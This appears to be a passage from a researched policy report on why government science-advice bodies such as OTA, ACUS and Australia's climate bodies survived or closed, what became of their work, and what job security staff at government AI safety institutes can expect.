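| ACUS | Statute | Federal agencies | 1968–1995; since 2010 | Congress, by defunding | Yes, under the same act |
| AHCPR, now AHRQ | Statute | Health department | Since 1989 | Survived 1995; department announced a merger in 2025 | — |
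| National Science Board | Statute | President and Congress | Since 1950 | White House dismissed all members in 2026, but the board still exists in law | No new members by July 2026 |
| Science Council of Canada | Statute | Canadian government | 1966–1992 | Mulroney's majority government | No, but other councils followed |
| National Round Table, Canada | Statute | Canadian government | Until 2013 | Harper's majority government | No |
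| National Science Advisor, Canada | Government decision | Prime minister, then industry department | 2004–2008 | Harper's minority government closed the office | As a new post in 2017 |
| Climate Commission, Australia | Government decision | Australian government | 2011–2013 | Abbott's government, by phone call | As a private body within a week |
| Climate Change Authority, Australia | Statute | Australian government | Since 2012 | Two bills to abolish it failed | — |
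| US AI testing center | Department's decision | Commerce Department | Since 2023 | Still open; renamed twice | — |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision | Science department, then Cabinet Office | Since 2023 | Still open; renamed and moved | — |

**Legal footing.** When a body was founded by law, its opponents could not close it by executive decision alone, and finding another way to close or weaken it sometimes took them years. The clearest example is Australia, where the Climate Change Authority had a founding law and survived, while the Climate Commission had none and was closed. Senators defending the carbon price also helped to save the Authority.

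Five of the nine closures came within a little over two years of a change in which party controlled the government or Congress, which fits Lewis's results. The other four came under leaders who had been in office for years, so a body that survives the first months of a new government is not necessarily safe.

**Breadth of support** is probably important, but it is the hardest factor to measure. In 1995 OTA and ACUS both had respected allies, but too few of them had power over the spending bill. ACUS's allies were more useful later, when they had years to lobby for its return.

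**Size.** In the American data, neither a separate budget line nor the size of an agency's first budget made much difference to its survival. Among the cases, being small did not save OTA or ACUS, but it probably helped ACUS to return.

Conflict with powerful interests may seem more important than it was, because disputes with surgeons, presidents and missile-defense supporters make these histories memorable. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would come soon after visible failures or acts of disloyalty, but they did not test this. Changing course to satisfy critics is not a reliable defense. Among 142 independent US agencies, those that adapted on their own initiative were more likely to close, though staying the same did not clearly help. AHCPR's decision to drop its guidelines may therefore be a poor model for other bodies.

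**Duties that others depend on** have the most consistent support as a predictor, because both the American and British studies found that regulators last longer. In his 2004 article, Lewis estimated that a regulatory agency had about a 48 percent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. In the summary of their British study, Greasley and Hanretty single out regulators, although they had expected bodies set up for their expertise to outlast those representing interest groups.

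An advisory body can sometimes get some of a regulator's protection from abolition without becoming one, as EPA's clean air committee did through its legal role in reviewing pollution limits. A duty to consult an adviser gives weaker protection, and it did not save the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). A duty probably protects an adviser only if someone with power loses something when the advice stops.

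### Why the cases can't give a survival rate

Of the bodies in the table, five of the eight with founding laws ended, as did four of the six without one. The table, like the wider record, overrepresents closures, so these counts don't show that a law makes almost no difference or that about two-thirds of advisory bodies eventually close. AHCPR and the Climate Change Authority are included because they survived well-known attempts to close them, and the AI institutes are included whatever happens to them.

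This selection could also reverse the apparent effect of a founding law. Suppose such laws protect most bodies so well that nobody writes about them, while the few statutory bodies that close become famous. A table of well-known cases would then include the closures but omit the survivors, and founding laws would look useless even if more famous cases were added.

The cases can still disprove claims that a statute or a small budget, for example, always protects an expert body. They can also show how a government got around a body's protections, which a large dataset would record only as a closure or miss.

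Estimating a survival rate would require a list of bodies drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them. Researchers could take every advisory committee in the federal database in 1997, record its founding instrument and duties, and follow it each year until it closed or the study ended. To test whether laws protect bodies regardless of their political support, they would also need to measure that support before any attempt at closure, for example by counting how often members of Congress from each party had asked for the body's advice. They would need to record members, meetings and budgets as well as charters, or they would count a committee that no longer met as a survivor.

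## Whether the work outlasts the body

After a science-advice body closes, its documents, methods, function and working relationship with decision-makers may each survive or disappear. Anyone with a copy can keep the documents. Methods survive only if people keep using them, and the function continues only if somebody pays for new analysis. The working relationship is the hardest to preserve, because decision-makers have to keep asking for the analysis and expect to use it. Nearly all of OTA's documents survived, but Congress spent more than 20 years rebuilding part of its function elsewhere.

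### OTA's reports after 1995

OTA's staff scanned its reports as the office closed, and outside organizations then kept them available. Princeton University's public policy school put the official publications online. The Federation of American Scientists later published a larger collection with interviews and previously unreleased memos, and was still maintaining it in October 2026. Most of the reports had been public from the start, so neither organization needed the government's help to keep them.

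Congress was still using at least some of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports six years after the office closed. In November 2001, after someone had mailed anthrax to journalists and a senator, members at a hearing cited the office's 1993 report on weapons of mass destruction, according to The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*. The report had warned that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington in the right weather could kill up to three million people.

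One hearing is thin evidence of lasting influence, especially in an article that argues for reviving OTA, where a striking example helps the case. The article also cites a 1990 survey in which half of the congressional staff who responded called OTA very useful and none called it "not useful", but staff could still ask OTA questions then. The archive could help in 2001 because anthrax was as dangerous as it had been in 1993. It would have been much less useful on a subject such as the internet, which had changed a great deal since then.

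OTA had money for an orderly closure, and its staff used the time to prepare an archive. Other bodies' work has disappeared from view more abruptly. In the summer of 2025 the website of the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research, went offline, along with the national climate assessments. The administration had dismissed the people writing the next assessment that spring. People who knew about the published assessments could still find copies elsewhere, but links to the official versions stopped working. Because the reports were as public as OTA's had been, the main loss was easy access to them. The loss would have been worse for data that nobody outside had copied.

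### GAO's slow start

Congress began moving OTA's function to GAO in 2001, when it told the agency to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators suggested border control as the subject, and GAO settled on biometrics, such as fingerprint and face recognition. It used its ordinary audit procedures and got advice from 35 outside experts at two meetings that the National Academies convened. The report came out in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed.

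For years Congress praised this work but gave it little money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bills to give GAO $2 million a year for assessments died in committee in 2004, and the House rejected an amendment to add $30 million for a technology center there. That year the Senate Appropriations Committee wanted GAO to limit itself to assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. GAO published 16 assessments from 2002 to 2019, about one a year.

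The function recovered properly only after January 2019, when GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team at Congress's direction. The team had 49 staff that year and expected to have 175 in 2025, 42 of them with PhDs, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). By then it had published 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers. In 2024 it gave members of Congress and their staff more than 90 technical consultations, some within 24 hours.

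| | OTA in 1995 | GAO's team in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 143 permanent posts | 175 expected, some of whom audit federal science programs |
| In-depth assessments | 26 in the last fiscal year | 32 in about six years |
| Who could start one | A committee chair, OTA's board, or its director in consultation with the board | Congress or GAO itself |
| Congressional board | 12 members, split evenly between the parties | None |
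| Founding law | 1972 act | None of its own |

The team is now larger than OTA was but produces far fewer assessments, partly because it has other duties. GAO has started issuing shorter assessments to work faster. The team's legal position is also weaker than OTA's. Congress has mostly given GAO instructions on technology assessment in the reports that accompany spending bills, so a later committee could leave them out. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was looking for sponsors for its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to authorize the team and make it permanent.

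### The risks of a larger host

GAO has more than 3,000 staff, which protects a small team within it from being singled out as OTA was. But the team is exposed to GAO's political disputes. During Trump's second term, GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office has replied that an arm of Congress has no authority over the administration. House Republicans have proposed deep cuts to GAO in both years since.

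| Fiscal year | House committee's bill | Senate version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $415.4 million | $811.9 million | $811.9 million, the same as in 2025 |
| 2027 | $611.9 million | $860 million, in a November draft | Unsettled in early December 2026 |

Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025) reported that the first proposal would have cut GAO's budget by almost half. The second would cut it by a quarter, which could eliminate more than 1,000 staff positions, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Both passed the House Appropriations Committee by 34 votes to 28. David Valadao, the Republican in charge of the 2027 bill, said it would refocus spending on "core responsibilities", according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Legislative Branch Appropriations Act* (2026). The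 bill would also stop GAO from suing the administration for withholding money Congress had appropriated, unless Congress specifically authorized the lawsuit.

That provision suggests the dispute is about GAO's role as a watchdog and has little to do with technology assessment. The team could still lose staff because of it.

The Senate has resisted the cuts both times. Its latest draft gives GAO the full amount the agency requested and omits the limit on lawsuits (Heller, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, 2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported that temporary funding was due to run out on December 11 and that the White House was preparing for an extension to March 31. An extension would let the new Democratic majorities settle GAO's budget.

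GAO has already lost staff without a budget cut. Almost 200 employees left after the 2025 budget fight, many through early retirement or buyouts, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. It is unclear how many worked on technology assessments. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), GAO's acting head told senators that even the full $860 million requested would leave the agency with about 10 percent fewer staff than in 2024, because costs had risen while its budget stayed flat. She also named science and technology as one of five priorities, so the technology assessment team may lose less than the rest of the agency.

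### The link with Congress

Peter Blair, OTA's former assistant director, argues that GAO never replaced OTA's connection to Congress. OTA's board chose among requests from congressional committees and kept the agency's studies close to what Congress was working on. GAO has no such board for its technology assessments, and it produces far more audits than assessments.

GAO's figures partly answer his point. In fiscal 2025, 96 percent of the resources it spent on audits and other studies went to work that Congress had requested or required, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. But that figure covers the whole agency, and GAO says it often starts technology assessments on its own initiative to serve several committees at once. For example, it addressed a 2023 assessment of fusion energy to four committees and eight other members who had expressed interest. OTA usually worked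 on a question from a particular committee, so it could count on that committee to read the result.

The National Academy of Public Administration took a more favorable view of GAO in its 2019 study. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) reports that the academy found GAO and the Congressional Research Service able to support Congress in a "non-partisan, useful manner". Some people the academy's panel interviewed doubted that an "audit culture" suited studies of the future. The panel thought GAO could do such work but would need time to earn a reputation for it. It also warned that a new OTA would be vulnerable to the same political attacks as the old one.

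The panel thought the bigger problem was that Congress had too few staff who could use scientific advice. It proposed a small new office, led by an eminent scientist, to help committees hire their own advisers. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano, objected that such an office would be harder to defend than one with a bipartisan board to stand up for it. However, OTA had a bipartisan board when Congress closed it in 1995.

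The panel had trouble getting Congress to take part in its study. Only 24 of its 127 interviewees were current congressional staff, and only one was a sitting member. Some staff replied that they were too busy to talk, which supports the panel's point about overstretched offices, but the low participation makes the study weak evidence of what members wanted.

GAO says it has since "substantially closed" the gaps that the study identified. It now assigns senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who don't lead a committee, a group that OTA had neglected. But GAO is judging its own work, and other evidence is less encouraging. GAO published two assessments of generative AI in 2024, yet Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reported in 2026 that congressional offices still lacked independent expertise on AI and that briefings sponsored by AI companies were filling the gap.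 Even when GAO publishes a good report on a subject, busy aides may not turn to it for help.

Graves and Schuman (2020) argue in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that OTA's staff mattered at least as much as its reports. Committees could consult them like their own staff, and they knew Congress well and could connect members with outside experts. A revived office would have to rebuild those networks. Graves and Schuman would therefore leave most technology assessment with GAO, give its team more autonomy, and add a smaller office to look further ahead.

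A bill introduced on October 29, 2026, is meant to rebuild the relationship by law. Like Takano's 2019 bill, it would reopen OTA under a new name and let any member ask it for help, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The office would have to answer requests for technical help within 14 days. Its restored board would have to balance, as far as practicable, the number of full assessments requested by each party. The bill's sponsors include Jay Obernolte, who is also behind the bill to codify the US AI testing center.

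The bill doesn't specify any funding, and Congress had about two months to pass it, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which backs the bill, expects difficulty after the office opens, and titled its 2026 essay on the subject *Demand is the Hard Part*.

### OTA's model in Europe

European parliaments began copying OTA while it was still open. France set up a parliamentary technology office in 1983, Denmark and the Netherlands created bodies for the same purpose in 1986, and Britain and Germany followed within a few years. Each country adapted the model to its own parliament. The German parliament, for instance, hires a research institute to run its office. The European bodies formed a network, whose project database now includes GAO's 2025 account of its work for Congress.

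These offices continued after OTA closed because they had their own funding and served their own parliaments. Some had also developed methods that OTA rarely used. The Danish Board of Technology became known for conferences at which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. Graves and Schuman recommend that a new American office borrow from such methods, so technology assessment might return to Congress in a different form from OTA's.

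Denmark's board apparently lost its public funding around 2011 and continued as a private foundation. Like Australia's Climate Council, it kept its expertise and much of its method without government support. A foundation can still organize citizen panels, but its staff have to find clients to pay for them, and members of parliament have less reason to read a study they neither requested nor funded.

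### What would remain of AI evaluations

If an AI safety institute closed, its published tools and methods would be the easiest part of its work to continue. The UK institute has open-sourced Inspect, its software for testing AI models, so universities, companies and other governments could keep using and improving it. The US center's draft guide on measuring uplift is also public.

Teams that use the same method can get different results, which is why the international network of institutes has run joint tests. Some of the skill evidently lies in choices that written instructions leave out, and that skill is lost when a team disperses, as OTA's did.

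Nobody could copy an institute's access to unreleased models. A nonprofit that took over the US center's tests would have to negotiate its own agreements, and developers might refuse to give a less secure group models with weakened safeguards. It would also lack the center's classified settings and specialists from other agencies. It could still test models that are already on sale or free to download, but any warning would come after their release.

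The US center's results would be harder to preserve than OTA's were. OTA published nearly everything, while the center has reportedly had to hold back most assessments of particular models since June 2026, so outsiders can't archive them. The center's files would probably go to another agency or the National Archives, and by the time anyone published them, developers might have replaced the models several times. Old results would still help researchers measure how fast capabilities had grown, but a minister couldn't use them to judge whether a current model was dangerous.

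Another agency could take over the testing, as GAO took over technology assessment after OTA closed. GAO took seven years to publish its first assessment and 24 to set up a dedicated team. An agency taking over AI testing might start sooner because security agencies already want the results, but it would still need to hire testers, win the developers' trust and persuade officials to read its findings. Congress could tolerate a long gap in studies of slow-moving subjects, but even a one-year gap in AI testing would mean missing several generations of models.

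## What the precedents imply for a career at a government AI safety body

Someone who works at an AI safety institute can lose the job when the government closes the institute or while the institute stays open. Histories of science-advice bodies mostly describe closures, but recently far more people have left bodies that still exist. NIST, which houses the US AI testing center, shrank by 17 percent in 2025, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). More than 700 people left, none in a formal layoff. Only about 80 took the government's offer of several months' pay in return for resigning, and NIST reportedly dismissed about 70 new employees. More than 500 others presumably resigned, retired or reached the end of a contract.

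It is hard to tell how many of them wanted to leave. According to OPB's *Under Trump, 317,000 workers are out of the government* (2025), some 317,000 people left the government in 2025, and many of those who resigned or retired did so because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

The amount of warning has varied widely:

| Case | Did the body continue? | Effect on staff | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
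| White House science office, 1973 | No | Few moved to its successor | About five months |
| OTA, 1995 | No | 143 permanent posts ended | Ten months of doubt, nine weeks of near-certainty, then 60 days' severance |
| Canada's science adviser, 2008 | No | Adviser retired; seconded staff could return to their departments | Five months |
| Australia's Climate Commission, 2013 | No | Unclear for paid staff | A phone call on the day |
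| Australia's Climate Change Authority, 2013–17 | Yes | Fell from 36 staff to 9 | Years of announced plans to close it |
| NIST's newest employees, 2025 | Yes | About 70 reportedly dismissed | A few weeks of news reports |
| Head of the US AI center, April 2026 | Yes | Forced to resign after four days | None known |

Staff have usually had more warning of a closure than of a dismissal. Closing a statutory body usually takes months, but a manager can dismiss a new employee by email. Staff at AI institutes that, like the Climate Commission, have no founding law can't count on months of warning before a closure.

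### American employment terms

The US center, then called CAISI, recently hired technical staff on terms that give them little job security. It advertised for researchers to evaluate American and foreign models, and could extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. This suggests a term appointment, which ends on a set date unless the agency renews it. New staff may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". CAISI offered the same terms to cyber experts, who also needed a current top-secret clearance.

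The certification rule comes from *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service*, an order that President Trump signed in 2025. Previously, new employees gained permanent status unless their agency acted to remove them. Trump argued in the order that agencies had been keeping poor performers through inaction. He cited a 2005 report by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, that recommended requiring an active decision to keep a new employee.

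Judging new employees on performance is sensible, but an agency can now also consider its own needs and the government's goals when deciding whether to keep them. It no longer has to cite a performance or conduct problem to dismiss someone, as FEDweek reported. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, has told agencies that the burden is on employees to show why they should stay (OPM, 2025). A researcher who does excellent work on a subject that officials have lost interest in could therefore lose the job at the end of the first year.

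Appeal rights have become weaker too. Since September 2, 2026, people dismissed during probation have had to appeal to OPM instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board. OPM decides from the written record, and the staff who handle the appeal are supposed to have no connection with anyone involved in the dismissal, according to FedManager's *OPM Releases New Guidance*. But a federal judge found in September 2025 that OPM had unlawfully directed that year's mass dismissals, so employees have some reason to doubt its independence.

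Staff have more protection in a reduction in force, the formal name for a layoff. An agency normally has to give 60 days' notice and, under long-standing rules, lay off people on time-limited appointments before permanent staff. But it can let a term appointment expire without a reduction in force. Appeals against layoffs now also go to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

Permanent status may also protect some staff less than it used to. COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns* reports that agencies can move career employees whose work influences policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, where they lose important appeal rights. Someone who only builds tests seems unlikely to be reclassified, but the center's researchers also brief senior officials, so it may not be clear whose work counts as influencing policy.

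Other people work at NIST without becoming federal employees. Under its Professional Research Experience Program, a university employs the researcher and NIST supervises the project. Michigan Tech's *PREP0005262 Research Associate* (2026) advertised a full-time post on NIST's generative AI program from December 2026 through November 2027. Congress also allows universities to lend staff to agencies. IFP suggests such loans as a stopgap for the center, but not as a substitute for a larger budget. A research associate hired for one project may have no job to return to when it ends, whereas a professor on loan usually does.

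| Type of post | How it can end early | What the person can fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| US term appointment | No certification after the trial year; layoff; no renewal | Little, unless another agency is hiring |
| US permanent post | Dismissal during probation; layoff; dismissal for cause | Notice and appeal rights, weaker in policy roles |
| Loan from a university or agency | Either side ends the loan | The original job |
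| University associate at NIST | NIST or the university ends the project | Whatever the university offers |
| Director or other politically chosen post | Loss of the government's confidence | Reputation and contacts |
| UK permanent civil service post | Redundancy or dismissal | Help in moving to another government job |
| UK fixed-term post | The term expires | Depends on the employer |

### British employment terms

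British terms look safer, since a job-board copy of the AI Security Institute's advertisement *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* lists the post as permanent, with pay of £115,000. The institute's September 2026 advertisement *Misuse Red Team* offered most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 but gave no contract length, so applicants would need to ask.

Civil servants at risk of redundancy can use a scheme that helps them get interviews for other government jobs if they meet the minimum requirements. But moving could mean a large pay cut, because a "technical allowance" makes up about 40 to 50 percent of the institute's advertised pay, depending on grade, and an ordinary government job might not include one. The institute pays its 28.97 percent pension contribution only on base salary, and people on secondment may get different benefits.

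British research posts outside the civil service aren't necessarily more stable than those inside it. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year fixed-term post with a salary of £45,505 to £51,465.

### Where the staff dismissed in 2025 went

No one has a reliable count of where dismissed US federal scientists went. Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026) reported that no data tracked where everyone who left the government had gone. President Trump said those who left were getting much better jobs at much higher pay. Judge William Alsup ruled the 2025 dismissals of probationary employees unlawful but did not order agencies to take them back, partly because he thought they had "moved on with their lives and found new jobs".

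Some of those employees organized a survey to find out, and 27 UNIHTED, a group of former National Institutes of Health (NIH) employees, published the results. They got 306 usable responses from people in 12 departments between February 14 and March 20, 2026, according to Government Executive's *They were told they'd move on* (2026) and 27 UNIHTED's *Background on the Unlawful Probationary Firings*. When asked how long they took to find a new job, respondents most often said they were still unemployed, about a year after losing their old one. Around 80 had sent more than 100 applications. Among those who had found work, 49 percent said their pay was significantly lower and another 19 percent said it was lower.

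A quarter of respondents to 27 UNIHTED's *The Probationary Project* said their agencies had reinstated them, and another 15 percent said they had been reinstated and then dismissed again. Only about 11 percent of those who had found new jobs were back in the federal government. The report describes those who matched or improved their old pay as "a small fraction", but by its own percentages they could be nearly a third of those with new jobs.

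These results can't be treated as typical. The organizers shared the link as widely as they could, so there is no response rate. The administration fired roughly 25,000 probationary employees, according to Federal News Network's *Many fired probationary employees have not ‘moved on,’ survey shows* (2026), and the respondents made up only a little over 1 percent of them, even if all were eligible. The organizers didn't verify anyone's identity, and people who were still struggling had more reason to answer. Still, the survey disproves the claim that everyone had moved on, and it suggests that reinstatement often didn't last.

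Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, gives a more positive account. It found that a notable share of people who left the government had moved to universities, while others had joined state or local governments or become self-employed. Such companies rely heavily on online professional profiles, which people tend to update when they have a new job. Revelio also counted people who left voluntarily, so the two sources partly describe different groups.

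Specialization seems to have made finding new work harder. Former NIH employees told Fortune (2025) that public-health workers had few potential private employers, and that many scientists' skills were specific to their own laboratories.

### Do elections drive staff out?

Before 2025, changes of president had little effect on most civil servants' decisions to leave. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees and the Defense Department. In an average year, 6.2 percent of all employees and 8 percent of career senior executives left the government.

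Senior executives' departure rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about a fifth, in a president's first year. It was also higher in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics, mainly in his first three years. Over three years, about 20 percent of senior executives would leave an agency that was a high priority for a president who shared its outlook, compared with about 26 percent if a new president had taken office, disagreed with the agency's mission and gave it little attention.

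The center's advertised research jobs are roughly equivalent to federal grades 13 to 15, just below the senior executives. People in those grades were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and colleagues report the decrease as 0.4 percentage points in their text but 0.1 in their table, so its size is uncertain. They suggest that some stayed to compete for the jobs that departing executives had left.

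In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. This is compatible with the result on senior executives' departures, because there are only about 7,000 senior executives and their departures barely affect the total.

Neither study covers a year like 2025, when the federal workforce shrank by 10.3 percent, according to the Pew Research Center. Until then, most technical staff could expect to keep their jobs through a change of president. It is too early to know whether the next president will treat the dismissals of 2025 as an exception or a precedent.

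### What carries over to AI staff

AI researchers are less likely to be unemployed for long than OTA's analysts were, and probably much less likely than the scientists in the 2026 survey. The US center could hire without the usual competitive process because NIST had a "severe shortage of candidates" in the occupation. IFP thinks the center would have to pay senior researchers more than the normal federal maximum (about $195,200 in Washington in 2025) to compete with companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, later joined Anthropic.

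Not everyone at an institute has this advantage. IFP assumes in its estimates that there is one manager, briefer or other support employee for every six to ten technical staff. The skills of these support employees may be no rarer than those of OTA's support staff. People who specialize in government procedures or classified work may also find fewer employers.

The same demand makes institutes fragile in a way that OTA was not. Most of OTA's analysts stayed until it closed, but AI researchers can leave at the first rumor of closure, so even a threat that a government never carries out could empty an institute. Many of the best-paid jobs are at the companies the institute tests, so the public loses an independent tester to a developer whenever a researcher takes one. Returning to government later may be difficult, since the White House forced out Collin Burns over his previous job at Anthropic.

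### Joining or working outside

The best reason to join a government AI safety body is access to unreleased models, which people outside government rarely get. Advising from outside government is also hard work, as Peter Blair found after the Office of Technology Assessment closed.

An insider can also save work that officials would prefer to suppress, as Guyford Stever did with the 1970s report on chemicals and health. But Stever was the president's science adviser, and a junior researcher would have much less influence.

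Local knowledge is another thing staff can offer only while they are in government. Liz Crandall, a Forest Service ranger whom the administration fired in 2025, told Government Executive that she knew the unofficial roads and campsites in her area, which helped crews evacuate people during wildfires. She turned down an offer to return because she expected to be laid off, and now works for a conservation nonprofit. Jacob Saunders, whom the Medicare agency fired after five weeks, also refused to go back. "Once I had already gotten fired, what's stopping it from happening again?" he said. He was still looking for a full-time job a year later. Journalists writing about dismissals interview people who lost their jobs, so these two may not represent everyone who has served.

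Working outside government makes the most sense for people who want to publish. The reported halt on the US center's assessments doesn't apply to university or nonprofit researchers, who can publish without asking the White House. They can also criticize the government, as Australia's climate commissioners did once they no longer worked for it. But outside researchers depend on donors or grants, and they may have to wait until a model is on sale to test it.

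Which institute a researcher joins may matter as much as whether she works in government at all. In July 2026 Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic had credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their latest models, but hadn't credited the US center with any. The US center may have reported its findings privately, but a researcher who wants her work to change a model had better evidence that this could happen at the British institute.

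People can also try government work without giving up another job. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits as well as federal jobs.

### A two-year post with an election due

Suppose a researcher is offered a two-year post at an institute that a minister created without legislation. An election is coming, and she thinks there is an even chance that the next government will be hostile to the institute.

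To estimate the risk that the institute closes, she can start with the 4 percent yearly risk typical of American advisory committees and triple it to 12 percent for a hostile government's first year. She could also lose her job while the institute stays open. For a trial period under a hostile government, 14 percent is a reasonable estimate of that risk, because NIST reportedly dismissed about 70 of the 500 or so new employees at risk in 2025. After the trial period, she guesses 5 percent for a year under a hostile government and 2 percent for an ordinary year.

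| What happens | Chance that her job lasts two years |
|---|---|
| No hostile government | 89 percent |
| Hostile government in year two, after her trial period | 79 percent |
| Hostile government in year one, during her trial period | 71 percent |
| Hostile government in year two, but the institute has a founding law | 86 percent |

The last row assumes that a law halves the institute's risk of closure, the largest reduction that Lewis's research supports. With an even chance of a hostile government, her overall chance of finishing the term is about 84 percent if the new government would take office after her trial period, and 80 percent if during it.

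She should then compare this risk with the salary she would give up. If the institute pays $195,200 and a company has offered her twice as much, choosing the institute costs her about $390,000 over two years. If she has a 20 percent chance of losing the job early and would then be out of work for six months, her expected loss from the instability is just under $20,000, about a twentieth of what she gives up in salary. If she can accept the lower salary, the risk of dismissal alone is a poor reason to refuse the job.

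The average does not show how bad six months without pay could be for someone with no savings, a visa that depends on the job, or a family that has just moved. About 27 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey had moved for the federal job they lost. If a researcher's university agreed to hold her position for two years, that would help her more than a law establishing the safety body would, because she would have a salary to return to however the government job ended.

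A two-year American post that starts in January 2027 would end in January 2029, just as the next president takes office. The appointee would probably finish it, but the new administration could decide whether to extend it, so she should plan for two years even if the recruiter mentions four. A British post with the same dates would end before the latest possible date for the next election, though a prime minister can call one early.

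Before accepting a post, a candidate should ask the institute for an example of a decision its tests changed in the past year, and ask whether she could publish her work if officials disliked the results. An institute can be legally secure and still be ignored, as Australia's Climate Change Authority was. If the institute can't give her an example and she couldn't publish, she would do better to work outside government, even if the post were certain to last.

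If she takes the job and a government later announces that it will close the institute, she should start looking for work immediately rather than finish her reports first, as some OTA staff did.
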